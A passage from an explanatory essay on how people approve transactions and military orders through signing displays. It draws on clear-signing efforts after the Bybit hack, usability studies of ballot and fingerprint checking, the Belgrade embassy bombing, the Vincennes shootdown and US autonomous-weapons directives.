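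*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* also compared the descriptions of large transactions to a website's terms of service, because they may be so long that people sign without reading them. Another comment was that decoded call data already gets users about 90% of the way, but that they still lack an understanding of the actions themselves.

Translation is a practical obstacle because the contract reproduces one exact sentence, so a signature on a French version would not match an English one. MicahZoltu thought developers could support several languages, and had an earlier design that would make this easier. In it, the web page supplies a template with gaps, such as "Supply {amount} {token}", and the signing device fills them in from the data. The contract checks only that the signature covers an approved template, which is cheaper than building the sentence. However, the device must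 do more work, and every manufacturer must support the same template language.

The critic preferred standard formats, a list of permitted contracts stored on each device, and a different brand of hardware wallet for each signer. But different brands would not have helped at Bybit if each had displayed the same unreadable fields.

A follow-up post, *Enforceable Descriptive Operation Layer (against Bybit-like hacks)*, proposed securing a transaction's effects as well as its inputs, such as which stored data it changes and which other contracts it calls. A rule forbidding ordinary transfers from changing the first storage slot would have blocked the Bybit attack regardless of what the signers understood.

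### Adoption in late 2026

The industry has focused on descriptors, which work with existing contracts. The May 2026 launch combined the updated standard and registry with the reviewers' statements, software libraries and Cyfrin's ERC-8213, a fallback that works on raw bytes. It did not include Coutinho's method.

Earlier attempts made less progress. Sourcify had hoped to use the comments that programmers write in their contracts, but nobody can add comments to a contract that is already running. A proposal called ERC-4430 put descriptions inside the contract and had the same drawback. Sourcify also organised a working group that included the wallet makers MetaMask and Coinbase, but it broke up around August 2023 because nobody had time to coordinate it.

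Sourcify lists Trezor, Ledger and the software wallet Ambire as having live implementations, but it is still asking other wallet makers what is holding them back. It asks, for example, whether their devices can store a whole descriptor and check the reviewers' statements. Sourcify also says it fears having built something wallets don't need. It therefore seems premature for WalletConnect, a company whose software links wallets to applications, to say that the Ethereum Foundation has now removed every structural barrier to wide adoption.

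The standard was also still a draft in November 2026, with version 2.1 in use and version 3 in preparation. It had already deprecated version 1, which Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* still listed in mid-2026 as the version Ledger's tools supported. Owners of older devices, and anyone using a contract without a descriptor, may still have to approve a hash.

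## Whether people notice what an honest display shows

A device that decodes every order correctly still depends on its owner to notice a false one. Suppose a trusted display correctly shows HOLD GATE 8 to an officer who means to approve HOLD GATE 3. The officer may press the button without reading, misread the 8 as a 3, or see the 8 clearly but not know that gate 8 is the only way into the hospital.

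The officer has to avoid all three failures, so the chance of catching the false order is

q = L × N × U

where L is the chance that the officer looks at the display, N is the chance that someone who looks notices the wrong item, and U is the chance that someone who notices it grasps its effect. If each is 0.8, q is only about 0.51. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on officers approving signed orders. Researchers have tested voters, bank customers and cryptocurrency users, though, and their results give rough values for each factor.

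### People who do not look

The best evidence on whether people check what they are shown comes from elections. On a ballot-marking device, a voter chooses candidates on a screen and the machine prints a paper ballot, which a scanner counts. A hacked machine can print the wrong name, but the paper still accurately shows what the scanner will count. The voter is then in the same position as an officer whose trusted display shows an altered order.

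*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in mock polling places at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers bought real voting machines on eBay and modified them to change one of the 13 contests on every ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy a new machine was to use. An observer recorded who examined the printed ballot for at least two seconds.

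| What voters received | People | Examined the ballot | Told a poll worker about an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
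| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign had no effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. The statement about the official record got nearly everyone to look, but few found the error. Detection was high only when voters had a written list to compare with the ballot and then had to answer a direct question about it. That group had just 21 people, so the 86% detection rate is only a rough estimate.

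Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured looking and noticing separately. Of their 108 participants, 25 examined the altered ballot and 19 of those 25 found a change:

0.23 × 0.76 ≈ 0.18

Repeated reminders raised the share of voters who examined their ballots from 2% to 44%. Voters also examined shorter ballots more often, with 33% examining a ballot with five contests but only 14% examining one with 40. Kortum and colleagues concluded that voters can find errors but mostly don't try.

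That seems a little too optimistic. In Bernhard and colleagues' study, only about one in six of the unprompted voters who looked reported the error. Their task was harder in some ways, because they had chosen their own candidates, had no list to check against, and had only one changed contest to notice. Kortum and colleagues gave everyone a list and changed 40% of the contests for half the participants.

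A two-second glance is also a weak check. Appel's *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* describes observations by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in a real polling place. Half the voters did not inspect their ballots, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second on each. In the Ann Arbor experiment, people who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for those who did not.

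Checking works very well when it is compulsory. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum 2022) reports an experiment in which participants had to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from. They made four errors in 1,440 contests. But they knew to look for changes, which an officer would have no particular reason to expect on an ordinary day.

Even technically skilled people need such a rule. Administrators are supposed to verify a server's key fingerprint, a short code computed from its public key, before first connecting to it. When the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users about this, staff could not recall anyone ever verifying a fingerprint.

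A device can also require its owner to type in the important details, which forces the owner to look at them. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, call this "What You Enter Is What You Sign". An officer who has to type the gate number on the signing device cannot approve gate 8 by absent-mindedly pressing a button. But the officer must take the number from memory or a paper order, never from the laptop.

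### Differences that people miss

Even people who compare two numbers often miss a small change. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied banks that text customers the details of each payment along with a code to approve it. The customer is supposed to check the account number before typing in the code. According to the university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), participants played customers of a simulated bank while the researchers altered some of the payments. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when at least half the digits in the account number were wrong, and 61% of the time when one digit in eight was wrong.

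These figures include both customers who didn't look and customers who looked but missed the change. Customers who never looked would have missed both kinds of attack equally often, so much of the 40-point gap between 21% and 61% must come from people who compared the numbers, but not closely enough.

Studies of key fingerprints come closer to measuring N alone, because participants only have to compare. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, showed 162 people pairs of numbers on two simulated phones. Each person judged 20 pairs, of which 12 were identical, four were completely different and four differed only in one five-digit block just past the middle. WhatsApp and Signal use 60 digits in this format.

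| Length | Near-matches accepted as identical | Identical pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% |

The true rates among ordinary users may be worse, because Turner and colleagues excluded 22 people who accepted a completely different pair. The earlier results they cite mostly fit the pattern. Kainda and colleagues found no missed attacks with six digits, and Tan and colleagues found 35% missed with 48. As an exception, Dechand and colleagues found only 6.3% missed with 34 digits, but Turner and colleagues suggest that those participants were unusually attentive.

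The newest experiment tested a way to make the comparison easier. In *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation*, Blanchard, Selker and colleagues (2026) tested 178 volunteers with strings of 5, 10 and 15 characters and with paragraphs of nonsense words. Some pairs appeared side by side. Others slid together in red and blue until they overlapped, so that a mismatch produced a misshapen letter. For 15 characters, overlaying cut the average error rate from 12.4% to 6.5% and more than halved the time. It did not improve accuracy for 10 characters.

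Paragraphs remained hard to compare in every format. When the researchers replaced one character with a similar-looking one and showed one paragraph above the other, 60% of answers were wrong or missed the 30-second limit. Real orders should be easier to check than nonsense, because a wrong word may stop the order from making sense. But a long order usually still makes sense when a single digit is changed.

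A better display can help people notice much more. In Blanchard and colleagues' study, error rates for five-character strings never exceeded 6%, so a designer should keep each important field short and give it its own line. Words also work better than codes. Blanchard and colleagues report that Dechand's participants were about 97% accurate with fingerprints written as sentences, 94% with digits and 90% with hexadecimal. In Tan's study, accuracy against the strongest attacks was 94% for sentences but 46% for computer-generated pictures of unicorns whose features depended on the key. The poor result for pictures is a good reason to test Sourcify's emoji comparison before relying on it.

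Alzomai and colleagues had the customer's phone do the comparison because they expected customers to become apathetic if they had to check every payment. A machine can compare two records perfectly, but it needs both, so it can check an order against what the officer intended only if the officer has recorded that intention somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

### Seeing an item without grasping its effect

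Bybit's signers might have seen the 1 in the operation field and still not known that it would hand over control of the wallet. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) tested whether plain-language explanations of requests help cryptocurrency users with this kind of problem.

The researchers first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced. Of these, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few said they check the expiry time or which blockchain the request is for. Respondents found function names the hardest item to understand. About 64% mainly trusted familiar wallets and brands, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify. These answers are self-reported, so they may overstate how much people actually check.

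Another 30 people judged eight simulated requests in the MetaMask wallet. They signed the phishing request, a fraudulent one made to look legitimate, 40% of the time. They signed a transfer between two blockchains, which was ordinary but unfamiliar, only 23% of the time. Their confidence in their decisions about the phishing request averaged 3.8 out of 5.

In the main experiment, 128 wallet users each judged six requests that experts had classified as low, medium or high risk. Half saw a copy of MetaMask's standard screen. The other half saw the same screen plus a panel with a plain-language summary, the important fields and a coloured risk label with a short reason.

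| Request | Risk | Signed on the standard screen | Signed on the decoded screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 62% | 86% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 58% | 92% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69% | 67% |
| Move tokens between blockchains | Medium | 73% | 51% |
| Let a program spend unlimited tokens | High | 37% | 10% |
| Phishing request | High | 33% | 18% |

Qin and Duan counted a decision as correct if the person signed a low-risk request or rejected a high-risk one. They report an overall accuracy of 84.2% with the decoded screen and 67.9% without it. The table implies that accuracy rose from about 60% to 89% on low-risk requests and from 65% to 86% on high-risk ones. People approved more of the harmless requests with the decoded screen, so it did more than make them cautious. But they also became warier of moving tokens between blockchains, and a similar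 effect on military orders would delay some legitimate ones.

People using the standard screen could not tell when they were likely to be wrong. Their average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 on all six requests, fraudulent or not. With the decoded screen, average confidence rose slightly, reported mental demand fell from 68 to 43 on a 100-point scale, and frustration fell from 61 to 39.

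Some of the article's figures are inconsistent. The percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51 people, not 64 each, and several statistical tests imply 103 participants. The text puts both groups above 85% accuracy on the low- and medium-risk requests, but the table contradicts this. Depending on which figures are right, the decoded screen added either one second per request or seven. The drop in high-risk approvals is large enough that these problems probably don't change its direction, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

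A bigger difficulty is that the decoded screen both explained the request and showed how dangerous it was. Participants mentioned the risk labels more often than anything else, and one reported looking at them first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people obeying a red label without understanding the request. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because no group saw the explanation without the label.

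This matters for a trusted display because a risk label is a judgement by software, whereas "Gate: 8" is a field from the order. If an attacker could make the software label a dangerous order green, the officer might check it less carefully than with no label at all. One participant similarly said that a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

Qin and Duan acknowledge that their participants had no money at stake and no time pressure. Most were English-speaking retail users, and professional traders might judge the risks differently. A single session cannot show whether people learned to understand requests or were only cautious for a while. Participants also had instructions to examine each request carefully, which probably made L unusually high. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about U, and provides little evidence about whether people would read the explanation on a busy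 day.

### From voters and wallet users to officers

Officers should be better than voters at checking a display, because an army can make checking a duty, supply a written order to compare with the display, and punish people who skip the check. The four errors in 1,440 contests show how well this can work. However, wrong items were common in these experiments. Every ballot in Ann Arbor contained an error, a fifth of Turner and colleagues' pairs were near-matches, and a third of Qin and Duan's requests were high-risk. An officer might approve correct orders for years before seeing a false one, and their attention would probably fade.

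Correct orders also take the longest to check. In Turner and colleagues' study, participants comparing 60 digits took a median of 3.4 seconds to reject a completely different pair but 10.7 seconds to accept an identical one, because they could stop as soon as they found a difference. A hurried officer can therefore save the most time by cutting short the checks that almost always turn out fine.

Officers are probably not much better than other people at spotting a small change, because a map reference is a string of digits and rank does not make digits easier to compare. Orders are also easier to falsify than fingerprints. Turner and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need around 2⁹⁵ hash computations to produce a near-match for a 60-digit fingerprint, whereas malware only has to change one character in an order to turn gate 3 into gate 8.

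Officers have their biggest advantage in understanding, since they know the ground and the units. Familiar patterns also seem to help people notice errors. Among the Ann Arbor voters who chose one party throughout, 15 of 105 detected the change, and six of those 15 wrote that they noticed it because of a candidate from the wrong party. An order sending a unit outside its usual sector might stand out in the same way. But experience with approving requests is not enough. About three quarters of Qin and Duan's participants had used wallets for more than a year and two thirds had a background in IT, yet a third of those shown the standard screen signed the phishing request.

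Noticing an error also does little good unless the officer acts on it. In the Ann Arbor exit survey, five of the 44 people who described a discrepancy thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A junior officer who sees an unexpected gate number may likewise assume that the plan has changed, so the procedure should make it easy to stop and ask.

Elections can also tolerate far more missed errors than military orders can. If a few voters in each polling place complain, officials can investigate the machines before certifying the result, whereas a single missed error in an order may be enough to cause harm.

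A second reader reduces this risk, provided the first reader's procedure is already good. If two people detect errors independently at the rate of the unprompted voters, the chance that both miss one is

(1 − 0.066)² ≈ 0.87

At the rate of the voters who had a list and a direct question, it is

(1 − 0.857)² ≈ 0.02

The second reader has to be a different person, because checking one's own work again helps much less. Turner and colleagues found that people vary widely. Of those comparing 60 digits, 39% caught all four near-matches and 31% caught none. From these results, two people chosen at random would both miss a near-match about 19% of the time, while one person judging two near-matches would miss both about 35% of the time.

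The second reader could read the order aloud while the first follows on the display. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (Livsey, 2021) compared reading aloud with comparing by eye. According to Turner and colleagues' summary, comparing by eye was better at avoiding false alarms. Separate silent checks may therefore be better, and they also make it harder for one reader to influence the other.

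An attacker could target the officers least likely to notice a false order. Malware on the host could record how long each officer takes to approve orders and send the false one to whoever approves fastest. Bernhard and colleagues warn of a similar tactic in elections, where a hacked machine could target voters who leave contests blank and so may be less careful. If an attacker chose targets this way, the average detection rate would overstate the protection. An army could measure each officer's detection rate by inserting harmless false orders into exercises, and assign approvals only to officers who reliably catch them.

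## What officials and commanders see when they approve force today

An officer who compares every digit of an order is still approving a description of something they cannot see. A label such as "Gate 3" is reliable only if somebody numbered the gates correctly. Senior officials depend on labels even more, because they approve larger actions and often have less time to read. A US president can order a nuclear attack by choosing from prepared options, and the crews who launch the missiles do not see a list of targets.

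### Ordering a nuclear strike

The president alone has the authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, known as the football, that holds descriptions of the attack options. The president carries a card of identification codes, known as the biscuit. The contents of both are secret, but former officials have described the procedure in some detail. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned for changes to nuclear policy, gave one of the fullest accounts:

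1. The president confers with advisers, usually by phone, and chooses an option.
2. An officer in the Pentagon's war room reads out a challenge, such as two letters of the phonetic alphabet. The president answers with the matching code from the card.
3. The war room sends the crews a coded message of about 150 characters. It contains the number of the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.
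4. Each missile crew takes sealed codes from a safe and compares them with the codes in the message.
5. If they match, the crew enters the plan number, which selects targets already stored in the system. The crew then unlocks the missiles and turns its launch keys at the set time.

A 150-character message is too short for a target list. A precise military map reference takes 15 characters, so a list of 1,000 targets would need 15,000. The crew's check confirms that the message is genuine, much as a valid signature would, but it doesn't show what the missiles will hit.

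This is blind signing by design. Its advantages are that crews cannot leak a list they have never seen and can act within minutes. The land-based missiles also have a form of threshold approval. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and it takes two crews to launch. This prevents a rogue crew from launching alone, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on the order, since all the crews check the same message.

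The president sees more than the crews do, though perhaps not much more. Robert Patterson, who carried the briefcase for President Clinton, compared the options to a Denny's breakfast menu. One option might stand for hundreds of warheads. The chipTAN reader similarly reduced a batch of payments to a total, but a bank customer could at least look up the individual payments on another screen.

Like a PIN, the identification codes, as publicly described, establish who is speaking but not which option that person chose. Officers hear the choice and turn it into a message, so the president depends on them to send the right plan number. A trusted display could close this gap by showing the president the option and signing its number on the same device. It would still show only the option's name or a summary, so the president would have to trust that this description matched the plan.

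### What earlier review adds

Military staff prepare each option long before a president might need it, so planners have time to examine the targets one by one, estimate the casualties and ask lawyers whether each attack would be legal. None of this is possible during a missile attack, when a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. But a sound approval also requires judging facts that earlier review cannot establish, such as whether the warning is real, who fired first and whether a target still matters.

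An option's description is like a descriptor file in clear signing, and it is useful only if somebody has compared it with the full plan.

For much of the Cold War, civilian officials could not make that comparison. They wrote general guidance, military planners in Omaha turned it into a list of weapons and targets, and the civilians received summaries. Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020) describes how this changed in the late 1980s, when Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, and a small staff gained access to the details. They found almost 700 weapons aimed at Moscow. The planners had applied each piece of guidance so thoroughly, and with so much duplication, that the plan was far larger than the officials who wrote the guidance had realized.

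Defense Secretary Dick Cheney supported a full review, which continued until 1991 and led to deep cuts in the number of weapons the plan required. General Lee Butler, who took over the Strategic Air Command that year, also went through the plan's roughly 12,500 targets. He later called the plan absurd and irresponsible.

At one minute per target, reading such a list would take

12,500 ÷ 60 ≈ 208 hours

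or 26 working days of eight hours. A president with ten minutes would have about a twentieth of a second for each target. No display could make up for that, so the president depends on earlier reviewers having read the list. The Cold War summaries misled people without any malware and, as far as is known, without anyone intending to deceive them.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

The details of a single target take little time to read, but an approver can read every word of an order and still be wrong about what it will hit. The referent of a name, number or coordinate is the real person, object or place it stands for.

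On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it nominated in the conflict, according to The Independent. The CIA's director explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

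The CIA had a street address for the FDSP, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but an air strike needs coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which marked the building. The officer then estimated its position with "intersection" and "resection", methods the US military teaches for finding distant points on land, but the estimate was the embassy's location. These methods give only an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim an air strike.

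Let r(x) be the real thing that x stands for. A strike order that gives both a name and coordinates is consistent only if

r(name) = r(coordinates)

In Belgrade, the order named an arms agency but gave the coordinates of an embassy. Every screen could have shown both correctly, and the bombs would still have hit the embassy.

Several checks could have revealed the mismatch. Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the proposal, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The file therefore contained no warning that the location was an estimate, and military reviewers took it as fact. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this circular because it could not uncover the original error.

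Staff also searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the target. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. US officials had visited the new building several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had updated the databases. Satellite pictures showed no flags or other markings to identify the embassy.

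A trusted display would have changed nothing, because nobody had tampered with the data. The approvers would have seen the same name and the same wrong coordinates. Even an approver who had the correct coordinates would have had to notice a small difference. If the two buildings lay on a north–south line, the 300 metres between them would change the latitude by only 0.0027 degrees. A map or photograph would not have revealed the embassy either, since the maps the officer used did not show it and the photographs did not identify it.

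An additional field might have helped. Tenet told Congress that people who nominate targets in cities should state how they found the location and how confident they are. A display reading "LOCATION: ESTIMATED FROM STREET ADDRESS" would have given the approvers a reason to ask questions. Someone would have to enter those words before a trusted display could prevent malware from removing them.

One intelligence officer, who had learned of the proposal by chance, suspected a mistake because he or she remembered that the FDSP was a block away. On 4 May the officer phoned the task force in Naples to report the discrepancy. That evening the officer found supporting information, but left for two days of training without passing it on. On 7 May the officer returned, learned that the strike was planned for that night and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Europe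 later said they had understood the officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target.

Nobody had entered the doubt in the record, so no display could have shown it. The officer needed a way to attach a warning to the target, so that anyone about to approve the strike would see it, and a way to suspend an order already approved.

### The airliner and the track number

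On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight accurately. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The decision to fire came about seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. Captain William Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while he was also directing the gun battle.

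The first serious error was matching a radio reply to the wrong aircraft. Warships send radio queries that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. One operator received a military code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. But the airliner was transmitting only a civilian code. The operator had directed the query at the area around the airport, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. The military code was probably genuine, but it may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

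Another crew member then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens Rogers was watching. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, but small readouts at the operators' consoles could. As the aircraft approached, several people reported or believed that it was descending to attack. The table compares the ship's recordings with some of their statements.

| Distance from the ship, nautical miles | Recorded altitude, feet | What a crew member later recalled |
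|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, the highest altitude reached |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 feet |

A change in track number may explain part of this. Aegis gives each aircraft a number that the crew uses to refer to it. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474. The frigate *Sides* had also detected it, as track 4131, and the linked computers adopted that number. They then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. Cox (2018), a Navy historian, writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about the airliner by its old number, 4474. The crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

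The investigation's data confirm that the number moved from the airliner to another aircraft. Fogarty lists the airliner first as 4474 and then as 4131, and minutes later lists 4474 as an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Rogers's question and the crew's answer come from Cox, who drew on the investigation and a 2012 history. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, presents the number change as only one possible explanation for the altitude reports.

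The recorded speeds support the idea. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380, while two of the crew remembered 445 and 450. The altitudes fit less well. The distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and the ship's system stopped tracking it 40 seconds later. To reach 7,800 feet in that time, it would have needed a steep descent of more than 6,000 feet a minute. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell after the missiles hit, so some of the crew may have remembered a reading from those seconds.

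Stress probably also contributed. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, noted that the man who made most of the reports of a descent had a readout in front of him that would have shown a steady climb. He cited a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without checking the readout on his own console.

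Protection against malware would not have prevented this, because there was no malware and the recorded data were accurate. A trusted display that showed only the order would not have helped either. It would have shown "ENGAGE TRACK 4131: F-14", which matched the crew's intention, and the false label would have looked more official on a trusted screen.

A display that also looked up the track number and showed the aircraft's current data could have changed Rogers's decision. Before firing, he would have seen something like "TRACK 4131: 12,000 FEET, CLIMBING, 380 KNOTS". This would have contradicted the reports of a descent and made it easier to catch an answer about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

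The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He still recommended studying whether the large screens could show that an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Even if the flight data had been displayed accurately, therefore, Rogers would still have had to judge whether this was an airliner, in less than a minute and with his attention on the gunboats.

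A second approver did not help either. Rogers asked the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to approve an attack on an approaching F-14. Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no time to verify the identification and relied on the label he had received from *Vincennes*.

The captain of *Sides* had better information. He saw the aircraft climbing steadily, with no radar signals typical of an F-14, and judged that it was an airliner. According to Cox, the captain did not pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better data. Threshold approval would have been more useful if the second approver had seen data from *Sides*, because the two judgements would have been more independent.

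### The rules for autonomous weapons

Current US policy requires clear displays for some weapons but does not require trusted displays. The main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

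For both kinds, the interface must let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. It must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The example about actions is useful because a simple target display leaves out the action. An operator who sees "TARGET: TRUCK 12" also needs to know whether pressing the button will start a search, follow the truck or fire a missile. The rule would help an approver understand an order in the same way.

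However, the rule concerns operators, not the senior officials who approve an operation from a summary. It does not require a screen that is independent of the computer preparing the order, or proof that the system received what the operator saw. The directive requires suitable cybersecurity, protection against tampering, and data sources that staff can audit. A designer could meet these requirements with a trusted display, but could also argue that an ordinary, well-protected computer was enough.

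The directive also does not say how a system should confirm that a name or coordinate stands for the right thing. It does treat "unintended engagements" as failures to be minimised, and its definition includes using force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, as happened in the embassy bombing. Designers must also design systems to stay within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to stop or ask for more input if they cannot. This limits the damage from a mistaken order, but the embassy was only 300 metres from the intended target and could easily have fallen within a permitted area.

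Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Before fielding, the officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review. Without the review, the military must still provide a clear interface, but these officials don't have to check it.

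The rules may soon change. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending in late July. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, although the Pentagon may have issued a revision that is not public.

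The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the revision should contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. It also aims to prevent any company or adversary from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A similar rule for trusted displays would address the risk of malicious firmware updates. The memorandum does not mention operator interfaces or signed orders.

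The revision could also change which screens the rules cover. The current directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes targets or drafts orders could fall outside it, even though an error in that software might reach every weapon that receives the order. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the requirement for a clear interface could apply much earlier, when software turns a street address into coordinates or a radar reply into the label "F-14".

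Responsibility for using many of these weapons may soon pass to one organisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its job is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters.

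A memo of 30 November says the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers in robotics, purchasing powers and the choice of commander, but not how commanders will approve orders. A new headquarters with influence over purchasing could set one order format and one kind of approval device for all the services, which would be much easier before they buy large numbers of incompatible systems.

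## What a display could show for an order to AI-operated forces

A shared order format would have to put everything that matters on a screen that one person can read. Suppose an air-defence battery guards a supply depot on an invented island. It has four launchers, and AI software that detects, identifies and intercepts drones. A colonel wants to let the battery fire on its own from six in the morning until noon. The signing device displays this order:

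- ISSUER: COL R. HALE, 2 AIR DEFENCE REGIMENT
- UNIT: BATTERY C, LAUNCHERS 1 TO 4
- TASK: INTERCEPT. MAY FIRE WITHOUT ASKING AGAIN
- TARGETS: MILITARY DRONES, 6 TYPES ON LIST 4
- AREA: 4 KM AROUND 25U DR 4120 5830, UP TO 1500 M
- TIME: 7 DEC 2026, 0600 TO 1200 UTC
- LIMIT: 8 INTERCEPTORS IN TOTAL
- PROTECTED: CREWED AIRCRAFT, MEDICAL DRONES, 500 M AROUND HOSPITAL AT 25U DR 4385 5710
- STOP IF: STOP SIGNAL ARRIVES, OR NO CONTACT FOR 60 S
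- SOFTWARE: SENTRY 5.2, APPROVED 14 NOV 2026
- ORDER: 417, REPLACES 416
- EXPIRES: IF NOT LOADED BY 0545 UTC

The whole order is just under 100 words long. The last line sets a deadline for loading the order, separate from the time window, so that an attacker cannot hold the message back and release it after the situation has changed.

### Where the fields come from

Armed forces have long wanted machine-readable orders. In 2006 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) set up a group to develop the Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML), an unambiguous language for passing plans, orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robots. The group planned to start with a data model, which lists what an order can refer to, and then add a grammar, which sets how the parts fit together. Grammars for such languages typically have slots for the verb, who gives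 the task, who carries it out, what it affects, where and when. The first six lines of the colonel's order fill these slots.

SISO has since replaced C-BML with the C2SIM standard. *C2SIM in nutshell*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that C2SIM specifies the information that systems exchange but not how they exchange it. Developers have extended it to autonomous systems and tried the extension in coalition tests. An army could use C2SIM's vocabulary, but it would have to add a canonical encoding, like the one for Chepuri and Srivastava's robot missions, and choose a subset of the standard small enough for the signing device to show in full.

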